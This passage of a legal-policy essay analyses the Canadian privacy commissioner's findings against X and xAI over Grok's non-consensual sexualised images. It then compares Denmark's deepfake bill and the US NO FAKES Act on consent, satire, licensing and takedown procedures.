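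There were three versions of Grok. The @Grok account replied in public threads, so anyone reading the thread saw the picture. The chatbot built into X and the separate Grok app and website showed a picture only to the user, unless the user chose to share it. Events then moved quickly:

- 28 December: X and xAI learned, by their own account, that people were using Grok to make sexual images of others without consent.
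- 31 December: Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged.
- 8 January: xAI blocked sexual images of identifiable people on the @Grok account and limited its image generation to paying subscribers.
- 14 January: xAI extended the block to the other two versions.
- 15 January: Dufresne opened an investigation into both companies.

Several groups tried to count the images. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* analysis, used an analytics company's records of @Grok's posts. The account produced more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, made its own estimate, as did the research group AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Bloomberg's *Musk's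 Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a shorter count by Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes.

| Who counted | Period | Method | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images from 1–7 January; people checked a selection | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
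| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images, sorted with the help of AI | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images sorted by Google's Gemini; 100 checked by hand | Images containing people in minimal clothing | 53%, with no estimate of the total |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Analysis of images posted by @Grok | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

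The two large totals are closer than they look, because the *Times* counted only images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported that CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and scaled up from there to an overall 4.6 million images. CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, from which it estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000. This estimate is less certain because it rests on so few cases. Even if every image was classified correctly, chance alone could make the true number about a fifth higher or lower.

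None of these methods can show how many of the depicted people had agreed. Bouchaud offers a hint, finding that 97.5% of replies mentioning @Grok were to someone else's post. But that figure covers every kind of request, including factual questions, and only about a quarter of the mentions were requests for an image.

Dufresne's office did not adopt any of the totals. It only needed to establish that such images existed, which the companies did not deny. X Corp. said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, a figure that depends mostly on who complained. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the images made with its separate app and website.

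### A false picture is still personal information

PIPEDA applies only to "information about an identifiable individual". Dufresne's office found that a picture of someone undressed by software meets this definition even though the body is invented, because the picture appears to be about a specific person, and inaccurate information about someone is still information about them. The regulator thus adopted the argument for treating real and generated pictures alike, which agrees with what the EU's highest court said about the false advertisement in the Russmedia case. The law could hardly work otherwise, since a company could then escape its duties by making its information about people less accurate.

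Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) had already taken this view in January in *El uso de imágenes de terceros en sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a note on putting other people's pictures into AI tools. The authority also says that people can be identifiable by their clothes, tattoos or surroundings, even after someone has altered the picture. Uploading a photograph counts as processing personal data, even if nobody shares the result.

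The Spanish regulators also say that sharing a picture in a group chat or on a social network does not give general permission to alter it with AI. They add that the further a new use departs from the original context, the stronger its legal basis must be. If Marta's colleague uploads her beach photograph, even just to give her a funny hat, Marta usually won't know which company received it, how long that company keeps a copy or whom to ask to delete it.

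But the Spanish note does not set a consent rule. According to the note, many trivial or humorous pictures have no legal significance, and the household exemption often applies. It lists warning signs, such as sexual content, children, humiliation and believable false events, but states that none of these automatically proves a violation.

### Why the consent had to be express

Having decided that the images were personal information, Dufresne's office asked what form of consent they needed. It applied the guidelines that it had also used in the ChatGPT case:

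1. Sensitivity. Information about someone's sex life is generally sensitive, and so is information about children. The images showed people in sexual situations and purported to reveal intimate details of their bodies.
2. Reasonable expectations. Someone who posts a holiday photograph for friends does not expect a stranger to turn it into a sexual image. Often the person in the photograph did not even post it.
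3. Risk of harm. The images could damage people's reputations and mental health, cost them jobs or help blackmailers.

Each of these points toward express consent. X and xAI had no procedure for obtaining it in any version of Grok and did not check whether users had obtained it. The office therefore found that both companies had violated the Act's consent requirement.

The same office had been much more lenient with OpenAI a few weeks earlier, when it let the company rely on implied consent to train later models on filtered web pages. The two decisions are compatible because a filter can remove most private details from training text, and what remains usually has little effect on any one person. But a sexual image is about one person, and the only way to filter out the private content is to remove the whole image.

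It is unclear how far the reasoning extends beyond sexual images, because the office deliberately left other deepfakes out of the investigation. Under its guidelines, any one of the three considerations is generally enough to require express consent. Marta would not have expected her colleague's picture of her drunk at an office party, and it could harm her at work, so the guidelines seem to require her express consent for that too. But she might not have expected the picture of her in a funny hat either, so a regulator who applied the second consideration strictly would require express consent for many harmless jokes.

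### "Users bear primary responsibility"

X and xAI argued that their users were responsible for obtaining consent. In their view, the person who types a request starts the process and decides what the picture shows, so that person collects, uses and discloses the personal information. They added that people use Grok for personal and artistic purposes, which PIPEDA does not regulate.

Dufresne's office gave three main reasons for disagreeing. The companies offer Grok as a commercial service, even if a user is only using it for fun. Under their privacy policies, they collect what users submit, and xAI's policy also covers the pictures Grok produces. They also built the tool, run it and make it available. On this view, the companies are not exempt just because a user's personal purpose may exempt that user.

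This seems right for a service like Grok. xAI is more like a photo studio, which receives the customer's photograph, alters it on its own premises and hands it back, than a camera maker, which never sees its customers' photographs and which few people would hold responsible for them. Through the @Grok account, xAI also posted the altered images. It told the investigators that in many ways the account "is like any other user account on X". Taken literally, that weakens xAI's position, because it makes xAI the user who published the images.

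A British lawsuit raises another problem for the companies' argument. Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament, had campaigned for a ban on apps that digitally undress people and criticised Grok. She says people then used it to make degrading images of her, including a video implying a sexual assault. Her lawyers allege that Grok sometimes added sexual details nobody had requested, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). No court has tested this allegation, but if it is true, users did not decide everything the pictures showed, and consent to the user's request would not have covered the result.

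Holding the company responsible does not excuse the user. Dufresne investigated only the companies, and PIPEDA probably would not apply to a man who made such a picture for himself, but criminal law might. The gap is larger on the companies' side when a developer publishes an image model for anyone to download. If the colleague runs the model on his own computer, the developer never receives Marta's photograph, so most of the reasons for holding xAI responsible would not apply to the developer, and nobody is in a position to refuse the request.

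Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the findings as a warning that developers may be held responsible for misuse they could have foreseen. That is a fair summary for developers who host their models.

### Was the purpose appropriate?

The ruling did not rest on consent alone. X and xAI also failed PIPEDA's separate test of an appropriate purpose, which OpenAI had passed. The office considered four factors, which it took from an earlier Federal Court case:

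- Sensitivity: the images contained highly sensitive information.
- Business need: the companies had a genuine interest in offering an image generator, but not one that made sexual images of real people without consent.
- Less intrusive means: they could probably have prevented the images by adding strong safeguards before the launch, at a similar cost and without losing the useful parts of the product.
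- Proportion: the harm to the depicted people clearly outweighed any benefit to the companies.

The evidence on the third factor came largely from the companies' privacy impact assessments, in which a company is supposed to identify risks to people before it releases a product. X Corp. had assessed Grok's older image model but did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, reasoning that the account merely gave people another way to use existing features. It overlooked the obvious difference that @Grok published its pictures to everyone in the thread. xAI had considered that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation, but not that many people would, and it rated the risk of occasional sexual deepfakes as low.

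Other image tools offer some evidence that better safeguards were feasible. *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, notes that people had abused ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana far less visibly, although their safeguards were fairly basic. But neither tool posts its pictures straight into a social network's public threads, so more of the abuse may have gone unseen.

The purpose test partly depends on consent, because the lack of a consent procedure was one of the reasons Dufresne's office found the harm disproportionate. The office acknowledged that checking consent might be impractical on a social network or a free chatbot, but said companies cannot reduce their duties by citing difficulties they created. Where they cannot check for consent, they must effectively prevent the images.

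In practice, a rule that permits sexual images only with express consent bans them on any general-purpose service that cannot check for consent. This restricts Grok much less than a similar rule would restrict AI training, because Grok can block requests to undress people and still draw cartoons, edit landscapes and do nearly everything else its customers want. A specialised service could check the consent of any adults who want sexual pictures of themselves, as the office already expects pornography websites to do.

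### Recommendations without penalties

X and xAI's first response did not satisfy the investigators. The companies learned of the problem on 28 December but took more than ten days to make their main technical changes. X Corp. later said that its measures had cut Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half, but did not give the number before or after. Independent figures suggest a larger improvement in what people could see on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by 13–14 January fewer than 10% of sampled @Grok images contained people in minimal clothing, down from about half. But it also found that Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit images. xAI told the Canadian investigators that it had extended its block to those versions on 14 January, but gave them no figures to show that the block worked there.

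The office made five recommendations:

1. Suspend Grok Imagine on every product until the companies can show that their safeguards are sufficient. They refused, saying that their new measures made this unnecessary.
2. Within six months, adopt a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products. They agreed, while saying that they already had one.
3. Commission a yearly independent audit of the safeguards in all three versions of Grok until the problem is fully resolved. They agreed.
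4. Within six months, document that they regularly look for sexual deepfakes that get past the safeguards, and do not wait for an incident. They agreed.
5. Within three months, report on their progress with clearer warnings to users and better risk assessments. They agreed.

The companies also promised quarterly reports with statistics. They still disputed the findings and said they were taking all reasonable steps against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The office recorded the complaint as justified and unresolved.

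X and xAI could refuse the most burdensome recommendation because, as in the ChatGPT case, the federal office could not force them to accept it. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's news release *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), Dufresne called for the power to issue orders and impose financial penalties. The findings give an affected person only an official statement that the companies should have had her consent.

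### Regulators in other countries

Dufresne's office was among the 61 signatories of February's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*. A working group of the Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of privacy regulators, coordinated the statement. The signatories promised to share information about enforcement and noted that making intimate images without consent can be a crime in many countries. They did not call for a consent procedure, perhaps because they apply very different laws. No authority from the United States, where X Corp. and xAI are based, signed the statement.

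The main European data protection case is in Ireland, whose regulator supervises X for the whole EU. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced its inquiry on 17 February and said it would examine X's duties to follow the general principles of data protection, have a legal basis for processing personal data, build privacy into the design of its products, and assess risks in advance. Its findings on legal basis could answer, for Europe, the question that Dufresne's office faced. If the commission treats the images as sensitive data, as the Russmedia judgment suggests it should, X could not rely on legitimate interests alone. The commission had announced no decision by early December.

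Separately from the inquiry into images, the same regulators asked X in November to stop training AI on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, gathered about third parties. X confirmed that it had paused this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

Two British regulators have opened investigations. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened one, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. The office had announced no outcome by early December. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened the other on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October. Ofcom had narrowed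 it to illegal content after X fixed a separate weakness in how it keeps children away from pornography. If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Asato sued xAI in the High Court on 3 June, without waiting for either regulator, for breaching data protection law and misusing private information. She wants damages and an order requiring xAI to delete the images, stop Grok from ever generating more of her and keep her data out of training. As of late October the court had not granted the order. To comply, xAI might have to compare every uploaded face with hers, so protecting her likeness could involve creating biometric data about her and measuring many other people's faces.

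### Would criminal law or product safety rules work better?

The worst of these images, those of children, are a poor example of why consent matters, because a child cannot validly agree to appear in sexual material and a parent cannot agree for the child. Describing the wrong as a lack of permission is inaccurate and makes it sound less serious than it is. Criminal law deals with such images more directly. The Spanish regulators accept this, and say that cases with clear signs of a crime belong to the police, prosecutors and courts.

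Prosecuting users also seems practical for the most prolific posters. CIR found that they were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse in data it collected on 7 January, and it found full or partial location data for 20 of the most persistent accounts. But prosecutors would struggle with everyone else. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from requests by 8,500 users in eight days, and not all of them broke the law. Prosecution also begins after the image exists, whereas xAI could have refused the request.

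Product safety rules avoid that problem by making companies assess and reduce risks before anyone gets hurt. They also fit the five recommendations from Dufresne's office, which concern safeguards, audits, monitoring and risk assessment. The office did not recommend that X or xAI start collecting consent. The critics of consent are largely right about remedies.

Existing safety rules have not worked especially well. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had produced three annual reports without mentioning Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026, and Vergnolle asks whether enforcing the existing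 rules vigorously would do more good than adding new ones. Her criticism also applies to privacy law, because X and xAI assessed their own risks in Canada and underestimated them there too.

Safety laws can also miss part of a product. Britain's Online Safety Act treats an AI picture shared on X like any other post, according to the law firm Katten's *Ofcom’s investigations into AI platforms*. But Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images because the Act does not cover making them in a private chat, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reported. Canada's privacy law covered all three versions of Grok even though it does not mention chatbots. Parliaments can close such gaps, and the Canadian government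 introduced a bill with safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots the day before Dufresne published his findings. But a law that lists products will probably need amending again when companies release a new kind.

A better reason to keep the consent requirement is that other laws miss some of the images people object to, as with Marta's office-party picture. Much of the material about Asato contained no nudity, and she told *WIRED* that what mattered was "the lack of consent". A safety regulator would have to decide whether a picture of a politician pregnant in a kitchen is harmful enough to forbid. A consent rule depends on whether she agreed, which is easier to determine, but the rule would also let politicians suppress satire unless the law made an exception.

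Safety rules and consent can work together for sexual images. A safety rule can require generators to refuse any sexual picture of a real person by default, and any sexual picture of a child without exception. Consent then matters only when adults want such a picture of themselves made and can prove they agreed. Nobody has to search for the person depicted, and a woman who has never heard of Grok is protected without having to object.

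## Denmark: no sharing of realistic imitations without consent

A Danish bill would make it illegal to share a realistic digital imitation of someone's appearance or voice with the public without that person's consent. The bill is aimed at whoever shares the imitation, whereas in the Grok case Canada's privacy commissioner held the companies that generated the images responsible. Culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced the bill on 8 October 2026 and hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

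### A bill, not yet a law

Denmark does not give people copyright in their own faces, although many websites state that it already does. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reported that parliament still had to approve the bill when Stampe introduced it. No news of a vote had emerged by early December, but Olson (2026), in *Denmark’s unique deepfake law*, already treats the bill as a "new deepfake regime".

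Much of the confusion probably goes back to 26 June 2025, when the three governing parties and six others agreed to amend the Copyright Act. Folketinget, the Danish parliament, published a first draft that summer with a start date of 31 March 2026. A second version moved the start date to 1 July 2026. The government notified the European Commission of this version on 31 October, because EU countries must give advance notice of some new rules for online services.

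The Commission sent its comments on 3 February 2026. Preiss reported in *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* (2026) that the Commission wanted changes because the draft risked breaching EU rules and making platforms liable for too much. The text was still a draft on 1 June, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), and the July date passed without a law.

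The Ministry of Culture explained the second version at length in its notes to the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*. According to press reports, the October 2026 bill has the same two protections and satire exception, but some details may have changed after the Commission's comments.

### The two rules

The general rule, Section 73a, covers imitations of a person's physical characteristics, such as their face, voice and way of moving. A voice alone is enough if listeners would mistake the imitation for the real person. Section 65a covers imitations of performances, such as a singer's vocals or an author's reading of a book. A fake television interview with the singer is not a performance, so it would come under Section 73a.

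Both rules cover imitations made with simple editing software as well as AI, but not imitations by human performers. A tribute band could keep performing, and Bette Midler's complaint about a backup singer hired to imitate her would probably fail.

| | General rule (73a) | Performers' rule (65a) |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Everyone, including foreigners | Performers who are citizens or residents of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway |
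| How long it lasts | 50 years after the year of death | 50 years after the year of death |
| Satire | Allowed, unless it is seriously dangerous misinformation | Copyright's existing exception for parody, caricature and pastiche |
| Licensing | Only with the person's own consent | Individually, or through an organisation that represents many artists |
| Money | Compensation under ordinary Danish law | Reasonable payment for the use, plus compensation for further damage |
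| Criminal penalty | None | None |

The ministry also wants to protect artists who perform something that may not legally be a "work", such as a song written by AI. Athletes don't qualify if their performance shows only skill, stamina or tactics.

### What counts as realistic

An imitation is realistic if people could confuse it with a genuine picture or recording of the person. Adding discreet fangs or elf ears might not take a picture outside the rule, but turning the person into an alien should. The rule also doesn't cover a computer-generated portrait that looks like a painting. De Ruiter's argument about dignity has the same limit, so it doesn't require cartoonists to get permission from the politicians they draw.

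Labels make the rule much weaker than it first appears. The ministry considers that clearly labelling an imitation as digitally generated makes confusion less likely and may take it outside the rule. Marta's colleague needs her consent to post the office-party picture without a label, but he may not need it if he writes "made with AI" across the picture, even if the whole office laughs at her.

The Danish rule covers only imitations that people could mistake for reality, so it is closer to a ban on deception than to a general right to control one's likeness. The ministry argues that this limit helps make the ban compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. But many people who object to a humiliating picture of themselves would object just as much if everyone knew it was fake.

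### Sharing, consent and protection after death

The bill would not ban making an imitation. The ministry thinks the harm comes from publication. According to its notes, people could still show a realistic imitation at a private party. The bill also does not regulate AI training, or a company that sends a generated picture only to the user who asked for it. It might cover the public @Grok account, but not the separate Grok app.

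The draft defines consent almost exactly as the GDPR does, and whoever shares the imitation must prove that the person agreed. The rule applies even if the sharer meant no harm, so someone who reposts a fake believing it is real also breaks it. Because the bill imposes no fines, the main consequence of an honest mistake would probably be having to remove the post, which makes the rule less harsh.

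People could withdraw their consent at any time, but only for future publication. If Marta let a travel company use a replica of her in its advertisements and then changed her mind, the company could not publish new advertisements with the replica. It is less clear whether the company would have to take down a video already online.

Protection would continue for 50 years after the year of death, so a person who died in 2027 would be protected until the end of 2077. The ministry wants to spare relatives and to stop fakes from distorting the historical record, but it thought permanent protection would restrict expression too much. The performers' rule adopts copyright's provisions on inheritance. The general rule has no equivalent, so it is unclear who could consent if a documentary-maker wanted to re-create a dead politician. In practice the documentary-maker would probably add a label instead.

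### Satire and social criticism

The general rule does not apply to an imitation that is mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society. This exception does not cover misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or important interests, such as their life, health, privacy, reputation or property. The ministry's examples of such misinformation include a realistic fake of a police chief encouraging vigilante justice and a fake celebrity urging people to make particular investments.

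Whether an imitation is obviously a joke matters a great deal, and the ministry wants both the picture and the sound to make this clear because many people watch social media videos with the sound off. Politicians and other public figures must put up with more than private individuals. News organisations may also show an imitation that is already circulating if they need to for their reporting on it.

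Justitia, a Danish think tank, worried that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", according to Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, a question to the minister from parliament's culture committee. The concern is reasonable because the exception matters mainly for satire that could fool somebody, which is also the satire that a complainant can most plausibly call misinformation. An obviously absurd parody doesn't need the exception, because it is not realistic and so the ban never applied to it.

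Stampe told the Danish news agency Ritzau that the courts would have to decide what was satire and what merely used satire as an excuse, which she admitted would be difficult. Someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak, and she found it very intrusive even though it may have come from a satire page. By her account, a satire exception would leave some people unprotected from imitations that upset them.

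Imitations of performances come under a different exception, for parody. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that Denmark added it to the Copyright Act in 2024, after its Supreme Court upheld an unwritten right to parody in a case about the Little Mermaid. Courts weigh the parody against the artist's interests and may rule against it if, for instance, it puts the artist's work in a pornographic setting.

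### A cloned voice, a parody and a private fake

Suppose a furniture shop clones a well-known Danish actor's voice for an online advertisement. Under the bill, the shop would need the actor's consent if listeners would think the actor had recorded it. If the clone also imitated one of the actor's performances, such as a famous reading of a fairy tale, the actor could claim reasonable payment. But Danish law already protects people fairly well against advertisers. The Supreme Court held in 1965 that nobody may use a person's image commercially without consent, and separate rules forbid television and radio advertisements from depicting or mentioning people who have not agreed. The bill would mainly clarify that this protection covers voices and make it easier to get the advertisement taken down.

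Suppose a comedian posts a video, clearly labelled as an AI parody, in which the culture minister promises to replace the national anthem with techno. The label probably keeps it outside the ban. If another user cuts off the label and reposts the video as news, the satire exception may not cover the repost, because it is no longer mainly a joke, but the comedian would still have done nothing wrong. A parody without a label could also be legal if it were clearly satire, since a false story about the anthem puts nobody in serious danger.

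The third case is a realistic fake that a man makes of a woman and never shows to anyone. Neither rule covers it, but existing criminal law may if the picture is sexual. Under Section 264e of the Criminal Code, a person who produces manipulated sexual material of someone else without justification can face a fine or up to six months in prison, even without sharing it. Danish legislators have therefore already taken a position on the private sexual replica, which philosophers find hard to assess. For a private picture that isn't sexual, such as one of Marta drunk at a party, the bill wouldn't protect her until her colleague posted it.

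### How people would get an imitation removed

The ministry's main aim is to get imitations off social media quickly, rather than to win people compensation. It relies on the EU's Digital Services Act, under which platforms must deal with reports of illegal content. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explains that EU or national law can determine what is illegal. Once Denmark bans an imitation, its citizens can use the existing procedure:

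1. The person reports the post to the platform and explains why it is illegal.
2. The platform reviews the report. If the report makes the illegality clear and the platform leaves the post up, it risks becoming liable for it.
3. If the platform removes the post, it must give the user who posted it a reason, and that user can appeal.
4. If the dispute continues, either side can go to court. Under the bill, a Danish court could order the removal of the imitation from the service where it appeared.

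This is cheaper and faster than a lawsuit, and it would help someone like Marta far more than a right to damages. But platform moderators, not courts, would make the first decision about satire. Platforms will probably remove too much, because they may have to pay if they wrongly keep a fake but usually lose very little if they wrongly remove a joke.

The procedure also starts only when somebody complains, and by then other websites may have copied the post, as in the Russmedia case. The Danish bill would give Marta a good way to deal with each copy she finds, but it would not help her stop the first one from being posted.

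### Does a face belong in copyright law?

Denmark already protects a person's likeness through personality rights and data protection, two of the three kinds of law that can do so. Placing the new rules in the Copyright Act is unusual, as the Danish lawyer Kristian Storgaard pointed out in *Denmark Deepfake Strategy Anchored In Copyright, Not Privacy* (Thompson, 2025). Copyright normally protects what people create, and a person's face is not a creation in the sense that a novel is.

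The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz called the proposal the right idea in the wrong legal framework. A member of parliament put this criticism to the culture minister in a question (Folketinget, 2025). The member added that copyright traditionally helps people share and exploit creative material through licences and payment, whereas this bill is meant to stop them sharing. The European Commission also doubted that intellectual property law was the right tool.

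The ministry partly agrees with its critics. It calls neither of the new rights copyright, describes one of them as a personal right, and wants to rename the statute the "Copyright etc. Act". The Act already protects some things that are not works of art, including ordinary photographs. On this view, the ministry has only put a personality right in an unusual place. The distinction is easy to miss. World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* (2026) uses the phrase "automatic IP rights" directly beneath that headline.

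Supporters of the copyright approach value its established process for getting material taken down, but this is a reason to use copyright law only for performers. The reporting procedure in the Digital Services Act covers all illegal content, so the general rule would benefit from it just as much in a statute on personality rights. Copyright law also has a stricter regime, which makes large sharing platforms directly responsible for what their users upload unless they have made serious efforts to license or block it. The draft extends this regime to imitations of performances, but not to imitations of ordinary people. The ministry acknowledges that this extension goes beyond what the EU directive requires, and it is probably one reason for the Commission's concern about platforms' liability.

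Another objection is that Danes don't need a new right because existing law already protects them, but each of the protections the ministry lists has gaps. They include the GDPR, the criminal law on identity theft and defamation, marketing law, and unwritten principles about the use of people's images. The identity-theft offence applies only if the manipulation is improper, and the victim usually has to bring the case. Marketing law covers only commercial uses. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, and applying it often means weighing competing interests, which is difficult. The new rule is easier for a moderator to apply in a few minutes, at least when nobody claims that the post is satire.

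A more serious objection is that a right resembling property invites people to sell it. The ministry states that people can transfer their consent and the right to use an imitation by agreement. For performers, the draft adopts most of copyright's rules on transfers. An unknown actor who needs a part may therefore sign away far more than a film star would, the problem Preminger and Kugler raised about American contracts. The new rules would not apply to agreements signed before they take effect, so they would not help actors who have already accepted broad terms.

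Ordinary people would be better off, because they could withdraw consent and no organisation could license their faces on their behalf. But if they consented in a contract, contract law would apply, and they might have to pay for the other side's losses if they withdrew. A time limit on licences, such as the one in the American NO FAKES Act, would protect them better than moving the rule to another statute.

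The critics are right that the general rule belongs with personality rights, and Denmark could move it there without weakening it. The performers' rule fits better where it is, in copyright law, because a singer whose cloned voice competes with her own records has much the same complaint as a songwriter whose song was copied.

### Interest elsewhere in Europe

Denmark planned to promote similar protections across the EU when it held the presidency of the Council in the second half of 2025, according to All Things Nordic's *Denmark to grant citizens copyright over their own likeness to fight deepfakes* (2025). The Netherlands had its own deepfake bill by August 2025, and Hugenholtz criticised its legal framework along with Denmark's. France and Italy have instead made it a crime to share certain deceptive imitations. Olson thinks other countries may follow the Danish model, which has attracted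 attention but so far few imitators.

The Commission also warned that Denmark could diverge from the EU's AI Act, which requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial but does not require the depicted person's consent. The conflict may be limited, because the Danish ban would not cover many imitations that are clearly labelled. A government that wanted to protect people from labelled fakes would have to go further than Denmark, which would make it harder to answer the Commission's warning.

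Other Europeans could benefit even if their own governments did nothing, because the general rule protects foreigners. A German woman could report a fake of herself that people in Denmark can see. But the platform might block it only in Denmark, where few people who know her would have seen it.

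## The NO FAKES Act: a federal right to license one's voice and face

The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act), a bill before the United States Senate, would give everyone a federal property right in realistic digital replicas of their voice and face. Anyone who publishes such a replica would need the person's permission. Like the Danish bill, the act covers sharing but not AI training. Unlike the Danish bill, it treats permission mainly as something people can sell, and they could license the right to others for up to ten years at a time.

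### Approved in committee, blocked in the Senate

Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, are the bill's main sponsors. It is the fourth version in about three years, according to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Manatt. The Senate Judiciary Committee amended the bill and approved it by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that TikTok and YouTube supported it, and that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had collected more than 16,000 signatures in its favour.

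On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Republican who had voted for it in committee, objected on free speech grounds. Coons replied that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). No later vote had been reported by early December. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

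### What the bill would prohibit

The committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or appearance. The definition applies only if the person never performed or appeared in the recording or picture, or if someone has materially changed the "fundamental character" of what they did. Remixes and remastered recordings don't count if the copyright holder authorised them. The picture of Marta drunk at an office party would be a replica, but a real photograph with her skin smoothed probably would not.

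The bill would make people and companies liable for two activities:

- Making a replica available to the public without authorisation.
- Distributing a product or service that is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of "specifically identified" people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose.

A website that sells a clone of one singer's voice fits the second description, but a general-purpose image generator does not, so its developer would not be liable merely because a customer used it to make a replica. Even an app that digitally undresses people in photographs might escape liability, since it wasn't designed to depict a particular person. This protection for generators makes OpenAI's endorsement of the bill, reported by The Washington Times (2026), easy to understand. Canada's privacy commissioner, by contrast, held the companies behind Grok responsible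 for the images it generated.

Marta's colleague would be liable only if he knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, that he was publishing an unauthorised replica. He knew, because he made the picture himself. Somebody who reposted it believing it was real could avoid liability by taking it down promptly after learning it was fake. The Danish bill is stricter about honest mistakes, though it imposes no fines for them.

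Writing "made with AI" across the picture would not protect the colleague, because the bill rules out disclaimers as a defence. In Denmark, such a label might make the same picture lawful. The American bill therefore comes closer to protecting likeness itself. It would give Marta a claim over a labelled picture that deceives nobody, provided the picture is realistic and the colleague shares it with the public.

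The committee added an exemption for purely coincidental resemblance, but it applies only if the person is not publicly known or their likeness has no commercial value. A studio whose synthetic extra happened to look like Marta would be exempt. If the extra looked like a film star, the studio could not use this exemption, though the star would still have to show that the studio knew it was publishing an unauthorised replica of her.

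### Licences, children and heirs

The bill sets conditions for a valid licence but does not define authorisation separately. Every licence must be in writing and include a "reasonably specific" description of the intended uses. The other conditions depend on whose likeness is being licensed.

| | Living adult | Child under 18 | Dead person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must sign? | The adult personally | The child or an authorised representative, with a court's approval | Whoever holds the right, or their representative |
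| How long can a licence last? | 10 years | 5 years, ending at 18 at the latest | As long as the right itself lasts |
| Can someone sell the right outright? | No | No | Yes |

These conditions on signatures and length do not apply to licences under a union contract that covers digital replicas.

Replicas that already exist could stay in use after a licence ends, if its original terms allow that. For example, if an actor gave a studio a ten-year licence and the studio made a film with her replica in the ninth year, the studio could keep showing that film after the licence ended but could not make another. The bill also does not include a right to withdraw consent early, although European data protection law and the Danish draft both do.

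The right lasts for ten years after death. Its holder can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness during the previous two years. Under the committee's version, keeping an old album or film on sale is enough. A singer's heirs could easily meet this condition, but Marta's family would probably lose control of her likeness after ten years. Heirs of people who died long ago could register too, so Elvis Presley's estate might control realistic replicas of him until 2047.

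### How a fake would come down

Someone who finds an unauthorised replica online could use a procedure modelled on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American copyright law from 1998:

1. The depicted person, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a notice that identifies the material. An electronic signature is enough. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that no exception applies.
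2. The platform removes the material as soon as is feasible and tells the person who uploaded it. Platforms built around users' uploads must also remove later copies that match the file's "digital fingerprint", an identifier computed from its contents.
3. The uploader can send a counter-notice explaining why the material is lawful. It needs a handwritten signature witnessed by a notary, a statement under penalty of perjury, and agreement to face a lawsuit in a US federal court.
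4. The platform may restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the person who complained has sued. It may also decide not to restore it.

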